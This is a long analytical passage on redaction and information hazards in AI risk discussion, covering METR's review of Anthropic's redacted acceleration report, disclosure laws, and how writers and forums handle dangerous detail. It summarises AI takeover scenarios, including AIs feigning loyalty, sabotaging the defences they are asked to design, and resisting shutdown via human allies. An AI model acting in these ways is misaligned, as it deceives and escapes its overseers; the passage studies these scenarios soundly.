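The largest redactions so far came in November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, using internal data, the results of unreleased models and interviews with staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is uncertain, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the speedup to the use of AI, but considered that figure very uncertain too.

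METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a summary of how Anthropic used its right to redact any non-public information from the published text. METR shared its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This time METR had a right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

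Judged by the four tests, these cuts are very different from the five in February. They were extensive and, by METR's own description, material. Some were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden. METR noted every important one in the table or the text, so readers at least know where the gaps are. That is an improvement on the Frontier Risk Report, even though much more is missing.

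The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of obstacles to continued acceleration in AI research and development. METR reported that it had seen no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. Infobae adds that METR was not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of the obstacles changed several times during the assessment. Because of the redaction, readers who disagree with METR about the obstacles cannot examine the analysis.

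Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and would give other developers a roadmap, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He called this a tradeoff and thought the company had made the right decision, but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

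His second reason is the familiar argument for withholding ideas that speed up AI development, which is a serious argument here. If a technique has doubled one company's rate of progress, rivals would want to know about it. But either reason would lead the company to hide the same lines. Anthropic would want to protect a valuable method even if faster AI were safe, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. The public can't tell from the redactions how much weight the company gave to safety.

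Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about it. METR therefore had to interpret the evidence, which weakens its attestation however honest it is. An outside reviewer can confirm that a single hidden number supports a claim, but if the hidden passage contains a dozen ambiguous measurements, readers would want to see how different experts interpret them. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal, according to Infobae.

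A company could reduce this problem without publishing anything more by giving the full evidence to a second outside reviewer, who would reach a conclusion before seeing the first reviewer's. Readers could be more confident in a conclusion both reviewers reached, and any disagreement would show how much depended on interpretation. Adding a reviewer increases the risk of a leak, but that risk seems worth taking for a conclusion this important if the evidence goes only to a few trusted people already used to handling such material.

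### The August wording

METR also compared two versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August 2026. According to KSL, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" and that Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could explain this.

In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the commentator Brinsa (2026) compares Anthropic's public and private statements about its speedup from AI. In public, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup but put it below a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR used figures from the private version to calculate the speedup implied by one leading indicator, and got 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been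 more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, so it was not false. But it left out the company's doubt, and a reader would probably have pictured something like 1.5. Unlike a black bar, the sentence gave no sign that anything was missing. Safety and trade secrets don't seem to explain the wording, since a competitor learns no more about how to speed up research from "roughly two" than from "less than two".

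The difference between 1.5 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought after reading her colleagues' report and the policy that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against the policy.

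Each of the four tests starts from a passage that the company has removed, so an outsider who applied them mechanically would miss a case like this. A fifth test would be whether people who read only the public version reach roughly the same estimate as people who read the full one. An outsider could check this easily by asking a few colleagues who had seen only the public text for their estimates and comparing those with the private figure.

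### Legal rules on redaction

All these arrangements were voluntary. Laws and codes of practice now set some minimum rules for the documents they require, but they protect a company's right to redact as much as they limit it.

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety documents, but allows redactions that are necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reason for redacting allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. A contents page that reads only "Appendix redacted" would not meet this standard unless the developer gave a reason elsewhere or the reason was too sensitive to give. The rule does not cover reports that a company publishes voluntarily.

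SB 53 covers the first two of METR's tests, scope and justification, but developers apply them to their own redactions. The act does not require anyone to judge whether a redaction is material or to compare the redacted and unredacted versions. Large developers must separately send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The unredacted text that developers retain would mostly become useful if an accident led to an investigation.

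New York's legislature went further in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. That version let developers redact their safety protocols to protect public safety, trade secrets, privacy and legally controlled information, but required them to show state officials the protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. They also had to keep the full text for as long as the model was in use and for five years afterwards. The state has since amended the act to bring it closer to California's law, and the amended version is due to take effect in January 2027.

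The European Union relies more on a regulator. Companies can sign its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show they comply with the AI Act. The Code's safety chapter asks them to publish only summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. They may remove whatever would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The European AI Office gets the unredacted documents, and companies must keep their records for at least ten years after releasing a model.

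European officials can read the full text and have legal powers over the company, but the Code has no provision for them to tell the public whether the summary is fair. METR does tell the public, but it has no power to demand anything from the company. If the AI Office published a short statement applying the four tests to each summary, European readers would have the benefits of both arrangements.

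Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote in February 2026, commits the company to publishing regular risk reports. In certain circumstances, the policy also provides for outside experts to read a report with few or no redactions and review it publicly. Of these rules, this one comes closest to requiring an attestation, but it is also the easiest to change because Anthropic sets the policy itself.

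### Standards for test results and evaluators

Two voluntary standards cover narrower parts of the problem, and METR contributed to both, according to its *Careers* page. STREAM, published in 2025, sets out how developers should report tests of dangerous capabilities, beginning with chemistry and biology. Developers who follow it disclose what a test measures, how they ran it and how the results affected their decisions. Twenty-three experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies were consulted on the standard.

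In these tests the sensitive details are usually the questions and answers, and a reader can judge the result mostly from other information. If a developer reported that its model scored 44% on a set of virology questions, a reader would want to know how many questions there were, who wrote and marked them, how experts scored on the same set, how many attempts the model had, and whether its safeguards were switched off. None of this helps anyone make a weapon. A developer that withholds all of it on grounds of public safety is withholding much more than the hazard requires, and a checklist makes this easy to notice.

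STREAM can't show whether the hidden questions were any good. An easy test with an alarming title could produce a frightening score, and a badly designed one could miss a real danger. To judge the questions, someone outside the company has to read them, and readers have to know how independent that person was.

AEF-1 addresses this second need by setting minimum conditions for an outside evaluator's access, independence and transparency. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems. A shared minimum would help because if only one evaluator asks for better terms, the company may give access to a less demanding evaluator instead. After its experience with four companies in the Frontier Risk Report, METR called for clearer standards on what a company should disclose to the assessor and to the public. METR's own history suggests that the first terms to set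 are that an evaluator should always be free to say that a review has begun and to say when a redaction affects its conclusions.

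## Describing AI catastrophe in public without giving a method

Someone writing a book, essay or scenario about AI catastrophe for the public can plan the argument so that it never needs dangerous details, whereas an AI company redacting a risk report removes them from a full text. But readers who hear that AI could kill them will ask how, and an author who withholds the answer looks much like one who doesn't have an answer.

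Authors have three main ways to describe an AI catastrophe in public without giving a method. They can argue from capability, which means stating what an AI system would be able to do and concluding that it could cause a catastrophe. They can name only a broad category, such as biological weapons. Or they can use a stand-in example, which is deliberately weaker or vaguer than the one they have in mind. An example is not a stand-in if it is the best one the author knows, however vague it is.

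### One paragraph written three ways

The sensitive paragraph in the invented report explains how a few people could use an AI system to kill a million. Any of the texts below, which describe an imaginary threat to food deliveries, could replace it.

| Technique | Replacement paragraph |
|---|---|
| Capability | "An attack on this scale now needs experts from several fields, and hardly any of them would help. An AI system as good as those experts would remove that obstacle for anyone who could pay to run it." |
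| Broad category | "Attackers could use an AI system to disrupt a country's food supply." |
| Stand-in example | "Suppose an AI system took over the screens that tell lorry drivers where to go, and sent every lorry to the wrong town. Drivers would notice on the first day, so nobody would starve. The attack that worries us also misuses a system people trust, but it is harder to notice." |

An attacker learns nothing about the method from the capability version, but a government can't tell from it which ministry should prepare. The category version gives the government that information, but it also shows an attacker where informed people think the danger lies. The stand-in is the easiest to picture, but its last sentence reveals two features of the real attack. Without that sentence, readers would wonder why a serious report treated lost lorries as a threat.

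None of the three versions supports the estimate of a million deaths, because it came from the method they leave out. The authors would have to either omit the estimate or say that it rests on unpublished analysis.

### Counting copies instead of naming a weapon

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems could defeat humanity, by which he meant kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He set aside why they would want to and asked only whether they could succeed. Earlier writers had imagined an AI far more intelligent than people, but Karnofsky assumed only that each system could do what a skilled person can do from a computer.

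His argument depends on how many such systems there could be. He assumed that training the first one would take 10^30 calculations and that running it would take 10^14 per second. At that rate, 10^30 calculations would run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. The computers that trained the system could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year each, a number equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

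A reader can check every line of this calculation without learning anything about weapons. A reader who thinks running the system would take a hundred times as much computing can redo the division and get about 3 million copies, which is much less alarming.

The size of an AI workforce doesn't by itself show that it could defeat humanity, because people could switch off the servers. Karnofsky thought that a large population of AIs would probably find some way to prevent this. In an appendix he sketched several possibilities, such as recruiting human allies, and called them speculative examples. He didn't want the argument to depend on any one of them. This part of the essay is the hardest to test, because ruling out one possibility doesn't rule out the others.

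Karnofsky also explained two omissions. He dropped one illustrative possibility because it "wasn't in good enough shape even for a footnote", and he did not describe how AIs would coordinate because there seemed to be many ways they could. He did not say that either would be dangerous to print, so although the essay is a good model of the technique, it isn't evidence that he was hiding a method.

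### A story with one route among many

One of the three parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is a story that follows Sable, an AI built by an imaginary company called Galvanic, until humanity is extinct. On the book's website, they explain in *Why did you pick this setup?* that they chose the starting point because it was "plausible and easy to write", and set the story close to the present because a later date would have meant inventing more technology. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* they add that they made events especially slow and comprehensible because readers would find a faster version harder to believe, though it might be just as realistic.

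These reasons concern the craft of writing, and neither answer mentions a risk of giving anyone ideas. On the same website, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the ending of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as their "actual best guess" of what is physically possible, and they don't present it as a weakened substitute for something worse.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the method matters less than readers tend to think. *Resources for Part II* points out that each choice in a story can be plausible while the whole path is very unlikely. If a story contains ten choices and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 11%. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that the outcome is easier to predict than the path because many paths lead to it. If they are right, an author can leave out or change the method without losing much of the argument.

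The argument then depends on whether the paths are independent. If there were 20, each with an independent 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 64%. But every path in the book needs an AI that has goals its makers did not intend and is powerful enough to act on them. If either assumption is wrong, all the paths fail together, so describing more of them would not make the case more convincing. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect accept this, since they say their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book, not on the story.

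*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a hostile reply to the book, objects that those arguments are vague too, because Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables and offer no theory that data could refute. The objection is mainly to their claim that AI systems trained by something like today's methods will have preferences very different from ours. Researchers can study those preferences without describing how to kill anyone, so withholding such details doesn't excuse an author from giving evidence for the rest of the argument.

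### What a broad category allows people to discuss

In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues imagined the next few years of AI development in detail and wrote two endings. In one, AI systems that only seem loyal kill humanity with a biological weapon. The summary bases its general conclusion on AI capabilities, listing superhuman strategy, hacking and weapons development.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, disputed the ending in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He accepted the scenario for the sake of argument up to the point where the AI tries to kill everyone, but questioned whether it would succeed. He argued that a world with the scenario's technology would also have much better defences, such as air filters inside the body and a fast way to prepare the immune system for a new disease. He also argued that if the strongest AI could cover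 the land with factories by 2030, the second strongest could install sensors and filters in buildings.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, partly agreed. In Kokotajlo (2025), *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, he wrote that real events would probably be messier and might look more like a war. He attributed the tidy ending to pressure on the team "to keep things simple and wordcount low". Scott Alexander, a blogger on the team, had also rewritten the material to make it more engaging. Kokotajlo did not say that a fuller account would have been unsafe.

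Buterin and Kokotajlo could argue usefully about a "biological weapon" without naming a disease. Buterin listed defences, but their disagreement soon moved from biology to whether people could tell that their AI was sabotaging them. Kokotajlo replied that if the only superintelligent systems were hostile, they would be the ones designing the defences and could quietly leave out those that mattered. Tom Davidson, another commenter, suggested that the company ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences, ask human experts for their own 50, and treat a good idea that only the experts had as a warning sign. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what such a gap meant. More detail about the weapon would not help to settle this disagreement.

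Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, instead replied to Buterin that a superintelligence would probably have a better method than any people can think of, so defeating the named ones proves little. That may be true, but it returns the argument to how capable the AI would be, which Buterin can no longer test against a particular defence. Another commenter suspected that disputes over methods are often really disputes over how much more intelligent than people the AI will be.

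Kokotajlo also challenged Buterin to write a rival scenario of three to five pages in which humanity survives. Yudkowsky and Soares invite unconvinced readers to write their own story. Such requests are fairly safe because they ask critics for details of a defence. But they also shift work from the person making the claim to the person doubting it, and a critic's failure to write a convincing future is weak evidence that none exists.

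### Arguing that extinction would be difficult

Someone who doubts that AI could kill everyone needs to discuss specific methods more than someone who believes it could, because showing that something is hard requires examining ways to do it and finding where they fail. A RAND team took this approach in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, the lead author, presented the work to general readers in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, under a line that said a little mathematics shows it would not be easy.

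The RAND team examined nuclear war, pathogens and malicious geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to do harm). It concluded that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025). AI could still cause great devastation if somebody programmed it to, connected it to critical systems and let it make decisions.

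A reassuring analysis can be as sensitive as an alarming one. An attacker who reads that a certain attack would fail at its third step learns which step to work on. Naming the three threats is harmless because everyone has heard of them, but explaining why each would fall short may not be. The names alone don't show whether the RAND team held anything back, so they aren't evidence of a safety motive.

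A comment under *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI in control of a population would not need a sophisticated weapon. People have carried out genocides with simple tools once they had power over their victims, and an AI with permanent control could take as long as it needed. This argument doesn't depend on any of the threats RAND listed, but it assumes that the AI has already taken control. Karnofsky tried to answer whether an AI could do so in his count of copies.

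### Burning the chips

The clearest real example of a stand-in for a method concerns preventing a catastrophe. In 2022 Yudkowsky published a list of 43 points on why he expected advanced AI to kill everyone. He argued that the first group to build such an AI safely would have to use it for a "pivotal act", a step drastic enough to stop anybody else from building a dangerous one. His usual example was burning all GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI.

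He added that he would not actually do this, because tiny machines would have to find every chip in a complicated world, and making an AI do that safely would be needlessly difficult. He called the example a mild overestimate of the power required. He used it for a political reason, which was that every pivotal act he knew of was far outside what people would accept, and he wanted one he could disown when somebody was outraged. He has written elsewhere that he has a different act in mind and that it is unacceptable too.

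Yudkowsky said he was withholding a better example because of how people would react. He didn't mention the risk that somebody might copy the act, but one of his readers admitted to avoiding the whole subject partly for fear of giving bad people ideas. Another reader replied that such caution had done more harm than good. This reader recommended thinking about a risky topic alone, then discussing it with friends over an encrypted service, then with more colleagues, and publishing once the value of doing so became clear.

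Yudkowsky used the example to test proposals for safe AI, and found that many fail when he asks how they would help anyone shut down all the GPUs. But the example is an overestimate, and if the real act is easier, a proposal could fail his test and still be good enough. The error favours his conclusion that the problem is extremely hard, and readers can't judge how mild the overestimate is without knowing the real act. An author who uses a stand-in should choose one whose error works against the conclusion. Someone arguing that an attack is possible, for instance, should pick an attack that is harder to carry out than the real one.

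Yudkowsky's example of how an AI might kill people takes this safer approach. He imagined an AI that builds microscopic machines with the help of a person who doesn't know the request comes from an AI. He called this a lower bound, meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this well, and said he chose nanotechnology because others had analysed its physical limits in some detail. He didn't claim to be hiding a better method.

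### When critics reject the example

A lower bound helps only if it is possible. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, said that nanomachines that multiply out of control have no basis in real biology or biochemistry, and thought it would be very hard to find a strategy that life has not already tried. Another commenter replied that large animals would have benefited from machine guns for millions of years but never evolved them.

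Yudkowsky had answered an earlier version of the objection, in which critics asked how he knew that even a superintelligence could predict how a protein folds. He remarked that he heard this less after AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts protein structures very well. AlphaFold 2 removes one obstacle the critics had named, but it doesn't show that the machines could be built. He also argued that a real method might depend on facts nobody knows yet, just as someone in the thirteenth century could study the design of an air conditioner without seeing why it would cool the air. This is a fair warning against overconfidence, but the same argument could be used to defend any example against any criticism.

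The dispute is harder to resolve when the author has a better example but won't publish it. Suppose a critic of the invented report calls the threat absurd because lorry drivers would notice the wrong address. The authors reply that they know this, and that their real example doesn't have the flaw.

That reply is weak evidence that the authors have a better example. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that they do. Suppose also that all authors who have a better example would say so, and that half of those who don't would say so too, because they are bluffing or have misjudged their idea. The reply should then raise the reader's estimate to about 46%.

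The authors could improve the stand-in, but each correction brings it closer to the real method. Answering objections one at a time also gradually reveals the method. If a critic can think of 1,000 possible methods and each "no, ours avoids that" rules out half of them, ten answers leave about one. The authors should therefore decide how much to reveal before the argument starts, using the same test as for any other detail, and stop there even if they seem to be losing.

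They could also drop the lorry example and argue from AI's capabilities. This would remove a distraction, but readers who wanted something concrete would have nothing to examine.

The remaining option is to show the real example to a third party. The critic and the authors would choose someone with the right expertise who works for neither of them, and agree on one question in advance, such as "Does the unpublished example support the published claim, despite the critic's objections?" The third party would read the example, discuss it with the authors if necessary, and publish only "yes", "no" or "I can't tell". A list of reasons would be more informative, but it would reveal the same clues as replies from the authors would.

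If a critic would approve 90% of sound examples and 10% of unsound ones, their approval should raise the reader's estimate that an example is sound from 46% to 89%. Approval from a friend who would accept half of the unsound ones would raise it only to 61%. It is therefore worth letting the critic reject examples, even if the search takes longer.

The third party becomes one more person who could leak the method, and their "yes" may encourage somebody to look for the method. The authors may reasonably decide that winning an argument isn't worth either risk. They would then have to leave the critic's objection unanswered and accept that readers who have seen only the lorries are entitled to doubt them.

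## Forum rules, deleted posts and text that AI systems read

An author who leaves a method out of an essay can't stop a stranger from posting a guess at it in the comments. Much of the public argument about AI catastrophe takes place on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement. Anyone can open an account and publish on LessWrong and the EA Forum, so moderators often first see a post when other readers do. Under Conjecture's rules, forums count as public, and its coordinator could refuse to release a result. A forum moderator can usually only remove material after it has been posted.

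Waiting a few hours to delete a post can matter. Suppose somebody posts the invented report's sensitive paragraph as a comment, 40 people an hour read it, and each has a 1% chance of saving a copy. The chance that at least one reader has saved it is 33% after one hour and 91% after six. Deleting the comment after six hours still keeps it from people who would have found it later through a search engine, but probably not from someone determined to get it.

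### What moderators may remove

The July 2023 version of the EA Forum's norms has a list of things that moderators discourage and may delete or edit out. One entry is "Information hazards that concern us". The list doesn't define the term or specify how dangerous a post must be, so a writer can't tell in advance which posts the entry covers. Moderators may also ban users.

The EA Forum encourages readers to report worrying posts from the menu beside each post, even if they aren't sure a rule has been broken. When moderators remove something, they tell the author and are willing to discuss whether a revised version would be acceptable. The author can also appeal through a form. In 2023 the moderators were working on a process for having someone outside their team review every appeal, and the August 2025 version of the norms still describes that process as unfinished. The moderators, the staff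 who run the site and some people at the Centre for Effective Altruism can read the appeals, so an author who defends a hazardous post in detail in an appeal reveals the hazard to all of them.

The closest thing to a review before publication is the screening of a new user's first post, which generally stays off the front page until an administrator has checked it for spam and broken rules.

LessWrong's fullest public explanation of how it would treat a hazardous post seems to be *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong's Infohazard Policies* (2020), by Ben Pace, one of its administrators. He thought people working on biological catastrophes agreed on suppressing even rough designs for pathogens that could kill millions, as well as weaknesses that an adversary could exploit now. If someone posted such a design, he would first move the post back into the author's private drafts, then talk to the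 author and introduce them to people who had thought about the problem. If the author seemed indifferent to the danger, he would remove the post. He knew the author could publish it elsewhere, but LessWrong ranks highly in search results and he did not want to make the design easy to find.

Pace wrote this because a user had asked him to delete a post criticising how the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was handling the coronavirus. As Pace understood it, the user worried that people who lost trust in the agency might later ignore a quarantine and die. Pace refused because he and his housemates were then deciding whether they could safely go to the shops, and needed to know when to trust official advice. He also thought institutions are most likely to improve if people point out their failures during the crisis.

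A commenter replied that the post was full of factual errors and that the complaint had been about LessWrong's standards, not about a catastrophe. Pace used "infohazard" for any damaging information, including an argument with a false conclusion, but Bostrom's definition covers only true information. Bad medical advice falls outside that definition, and moderators can deal with it by asking for corrections.

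Pace's essay describes one administrator's judgment and does not bind his colleagues. It says little about ideas that speed up AI development, except that he had spent time considering how to redesign the site so people could vet such ideas privately. The Alignment Forum seems to have no written rule of its own on hazards. It carries *LW Moderation*, the page Arnold and Ravid wrote to introduce LessWrong's posts about moderation. LessWrong's topic page on information hazards, which repeats Bostrom's definition, says only that the topic is for discussing the phenomenon, not for posting actual hazards.

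### Roko's post

The best-known deletion on any of these sites involved the other kind of hazard, information that would harm the person who reads it. In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known about risks to humanity's survival but had not given all their spare income to reduce them. The threat would encourage people to help create the AI sooner. He thought the punishment would fall mainly on those who had considered the argument, so reading his post might put someone in danger. People later named the idea "Roko's basilisk", after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

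Roko meant this as an objection to a design for AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, had proposed. Most commenters rejected the argument because an AI that already exists gains nothing by punishing people for past actions. Yudkowsky responded more angrily, in a comment reproduced in the Alignment Forum's wiki article *Roko's basilisk*. He called Roko an idiot and told readers in capital letters not to think in detail about whether a superintelligence might blackmail them. He said he was banning the post because it could cause "horrible nightmares", which Roko had said one person at Yudkowsky's institute was already having, and because it could give a superintelligence a motive to carry out the threat. He then deleted the post and the discussion below it and banned the subject from the site.

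The ban lasted several years. By 2015, when a LessWrong user wrote *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, it was no longer in effect.

On Reddit in 2014, Yudkowsky said he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko because he was shocked that someone who believed he had found a dangerous idea would immediately publish it. He had never thought Roko's scenario was right, but he was afraid that some variant of it might be. Since the post offered readers no benefit, he thought any risk of harm, however small, was a reason to delete it.

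In the expected-value test, this amounts to setting the benefit *G* at zero, which makes publication a mistake however small the danger. The reasoning is sound if deletion only removes the post. But if 500 people would have read the post and forgotten it, and the ban draws 500,000 readers, then the more harmful someone thinks the idea is, the more they should regret the ban.

Yudkowsky's explanation also came four years late. In 2010 he had written that Roko's post "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things", and readers could easily conclude that he accepted the argument. He later admitted he should have made clear that he didn't. Even in 2014 he withheld some of his objections to the basilisk, in case somebody found a way round the ones he gave.

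### How the ban spread the idea

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added the episode to an article about LessWrong on RationalWiki, a website critical of the forum. The editor inferred from Yudkowsky's comments that the forum's users believed the argument. The account grew into a separate article and remained the main source on the episode for several years, because the forum barred the people who could have corrected it from discussing the subject there. RationalWiki's editors had trouble following Roko's reasoning and thought he was promoting Yudkowsky's AI project, when he was attacking it.

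In 2014 the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk, and the magazine Slate called it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. When Yudkowsky replied in a Reddit discussion of the comic, moderators there deleted his comment, and a LessWrong user pointed readers to a copy, according to *Todays xkcd*. The moderators later restored the comment. Another user in the same thread thought Yudkowsky could hardly complain that people were learning about the basilisk from RationalWiki after he had censored discussion of it for years.

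IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* mistakenly attributes the sentence about nightmares to Yudkowsky, who was quoting Roko. The article also reports that Roko came to regret the post.

In *Meta deletion policy* (2012), Yudkowsky tried to write down the informal rules he had been following. A commenter noticed that the section on information hazards excluded mental health reasons, so it didn't seem to cover the basilisk. But the policy also let moderators delete discussion of any subject they had asked people to drop, which covers almost anything. Another commenter wanted the policy to state openly that the moderators' judgment overrides it. Others asked LessWrong to send authors a copy of anything it deletes, and someone replied that authors could still see their own banned comments.

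One participant questioned whether a forum needs such rules. He had run a discussion group for over a decade with no explicit policy beyond blocking spam and the occasional off-topic post, and nothing particularly bad had happened. His experience is some evidence for having few rules, though a group that never attracted a dangerous post would have fared the same under any policy.

### Removals that nobody hears about

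The basilisk shows that a removal can backfire, but not how often removals do. A commenter on the 2015 post pointed out that people hear about censorship when it fails, so it might work 99% of the time without anyone noticing. They added that Reddit doesn't tell users when moderators remove their comments, and that its technology forum had automatically removed every post about the carmaker Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. Someone else doubted that active users would fail to notice they were getting no replies at all, but this objection applies better to a hidden account than to a single hidden comment.

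If outsiders hear about failed removals more often than successful ones, they may conclude that censorship usually fails even when it usually works. Suppose they hear about every removal that backfires and 1% of those that work. If the true failure rate is 2%, then for every 1,000 removals they hear about 20 failures and about 10 successes, so two thirds of the cases they know of are failures. If the true rate is 20%, they hear about 200 failures and 8 successes, and the proportion is 96%.

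Roko's case also had unusual features that made a backlash more likely: many people had already read the post, the site's founder shouted at Roko in public, and the ban covered the whole subject. Under Pace's procedure, the post would have gone back into Roko's drafts and the dispute would have taken place in private. The 2015 post similarly concluded that if Yudkowsky thought someone might repair Roko's argument, he should not have used it to teach a lesson in public, and if he didn't, the ban was a poor way of teaching people to handle real hazards.

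Research on censorship gives some idea of when removal attracts attention, although it mostly concerns governments. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, studied China's 2014 block of Instagram. The block led millions of users to get software to bypass it. Many also used the software to reach Twitter, Facebook and political Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked long before, although they had previously shown little interest in politics.

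Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, found much less curiosity about material that people weren't used to having. They gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet, but the students sought out politically sensitive information only after the researchers had temporarily encouraged them to read foreign news.

Together, the two studies suggest that people resist losing something they already use but largely ignore what they have never seen. If so, moderators would attract the least attention by acting on a post before it has regular readers. But few people would miss one forum comment as they would miss an Instagram account they used every day, and no study seems to have measured how often removing a hazardous post from a forum draws readers to it.

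LessWrong or the EA Forum could publish how many posts it removes each year as hazards, how many people viewed them before removal, and how many reappeared elsewhere. Annual totals would not reveal what the posts said, but users could see whether quiet removals were becoming more common.

### Advice for biosecurity discussion groups

People who meet to discuss a dangerous subject have no moderator to delete what they say. Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024) advise such groups in *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*. Will Saunter adapted the version cited here for a course run by the training organisation BlueDot Impact. The guidance says it is not an official policy and invites criticism from readers who find it paranoid.

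The main advice is not to invent new threat models, meaning accounts of how an attack might happen, but to use well-known historical cases, such as smallpox or the Soviet weapons programme. If participants need something worse than history offers, they can imagine a virus with frightening properties as long as they don't discuss how it could have them. This stand-in suits a group planning defences, because protective equipment works the same way whatever the virus's genes.

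Bakerlee and Alexanian also list subjects that seem safe, and they checked the list with experienced colleagues. For some of these subjects, they say where the hazard begins.

| Generally safe to discuss | A possible hazard |
|---|---|
| An imaginary respiratory virus that kills 99% of the people it infects | The biological details that would make it so deadly |
| The fact that some suppliers of DNA don't screen orders properly | A list of the suppliers |
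| How much AI models can explain about classic biological weapons | Information about their ability to think of new ones |

If a conversation drifts towards a hazard, someone can interrupt, suggest a historical example instead, change the subject without explanation, or raise the matter afterwards. Changing the subject quietly avoids revealing which remark was important. Bakerlee and Alexanian also recommend agreeing at the start that anyone may interrupt. This should also help conceal the important remark, since an interruption reveals less in a group where people interrupt often.

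They imagine a weapon design that accounts for 5% of the risk of biological catastrophe over the next 30 years to show that even a small delay in disclosure is valuable. If nobody talks about the design, others will rediscover it in ten years, leaving 20 years of danger. Publishing it today would increase that by 50%, to 30 years. They conclude that this could add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk of catastrophe.

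That figure is correct only if the design by itself has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the design instead accounts for 5% of a total risk of, say, 10%, it contributes half a percentage point, and publishing it early adds a quarter of a point. That is still a very large harm, but it is a tenth of the stated figure.

Their historical evidence is more about drawing attention to a danger than about revealing technical detail. In a 1999 message, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later al-Qaeda's leader, wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only when its enemies repeatedly expressed concern that such weapons were simple to make.

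### Arguments for less caution

Bakerlee and Alexanian answer several objections to their own advice, including that people can't choose what to work on without studying specific threats. Like the commenters who thought policy work rarely depends on secret details, they reply that knowing about past weapons programmes and published experiments was mostly enough to set their own priorities. This is persuasive for someone deciding whether to work on air filters, which help against many diseases, but less persuasive for someone choosing between vaccines against two different families of viruses.

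A second objection is that someone less responsible will reveal the idea anyway. They answer that this may take a long time, citing Darwin, who had the idea of natural selection about 20 years before Wallace. But one famous example can't show how long ideas usually stay hidden, just as Roko's post can't show how often deletions fail.

They also generally discourage small groups of trusted, security-conscious people from inventing attacks, because it is hard to judge who is trustworthy, and even people who have passed official vetting have turned out to be spies or careless. They make more allowance for researchers who test whether AI models could help an attacker. Those researchers mostly study known routes to harm, and developers can use the results to improve their safeguards.

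They answer "Agreed, it's awful" to the complaint that all this damages people's ability to think clearly. They accept that caution stifles new ideas and makes the field harder for newcomers to understand, and they expect even the best possible compromise to be frustrating. Their advice is for beginners, and they think the case for discussing a hazard is stronger for someone who can reduce the risk.

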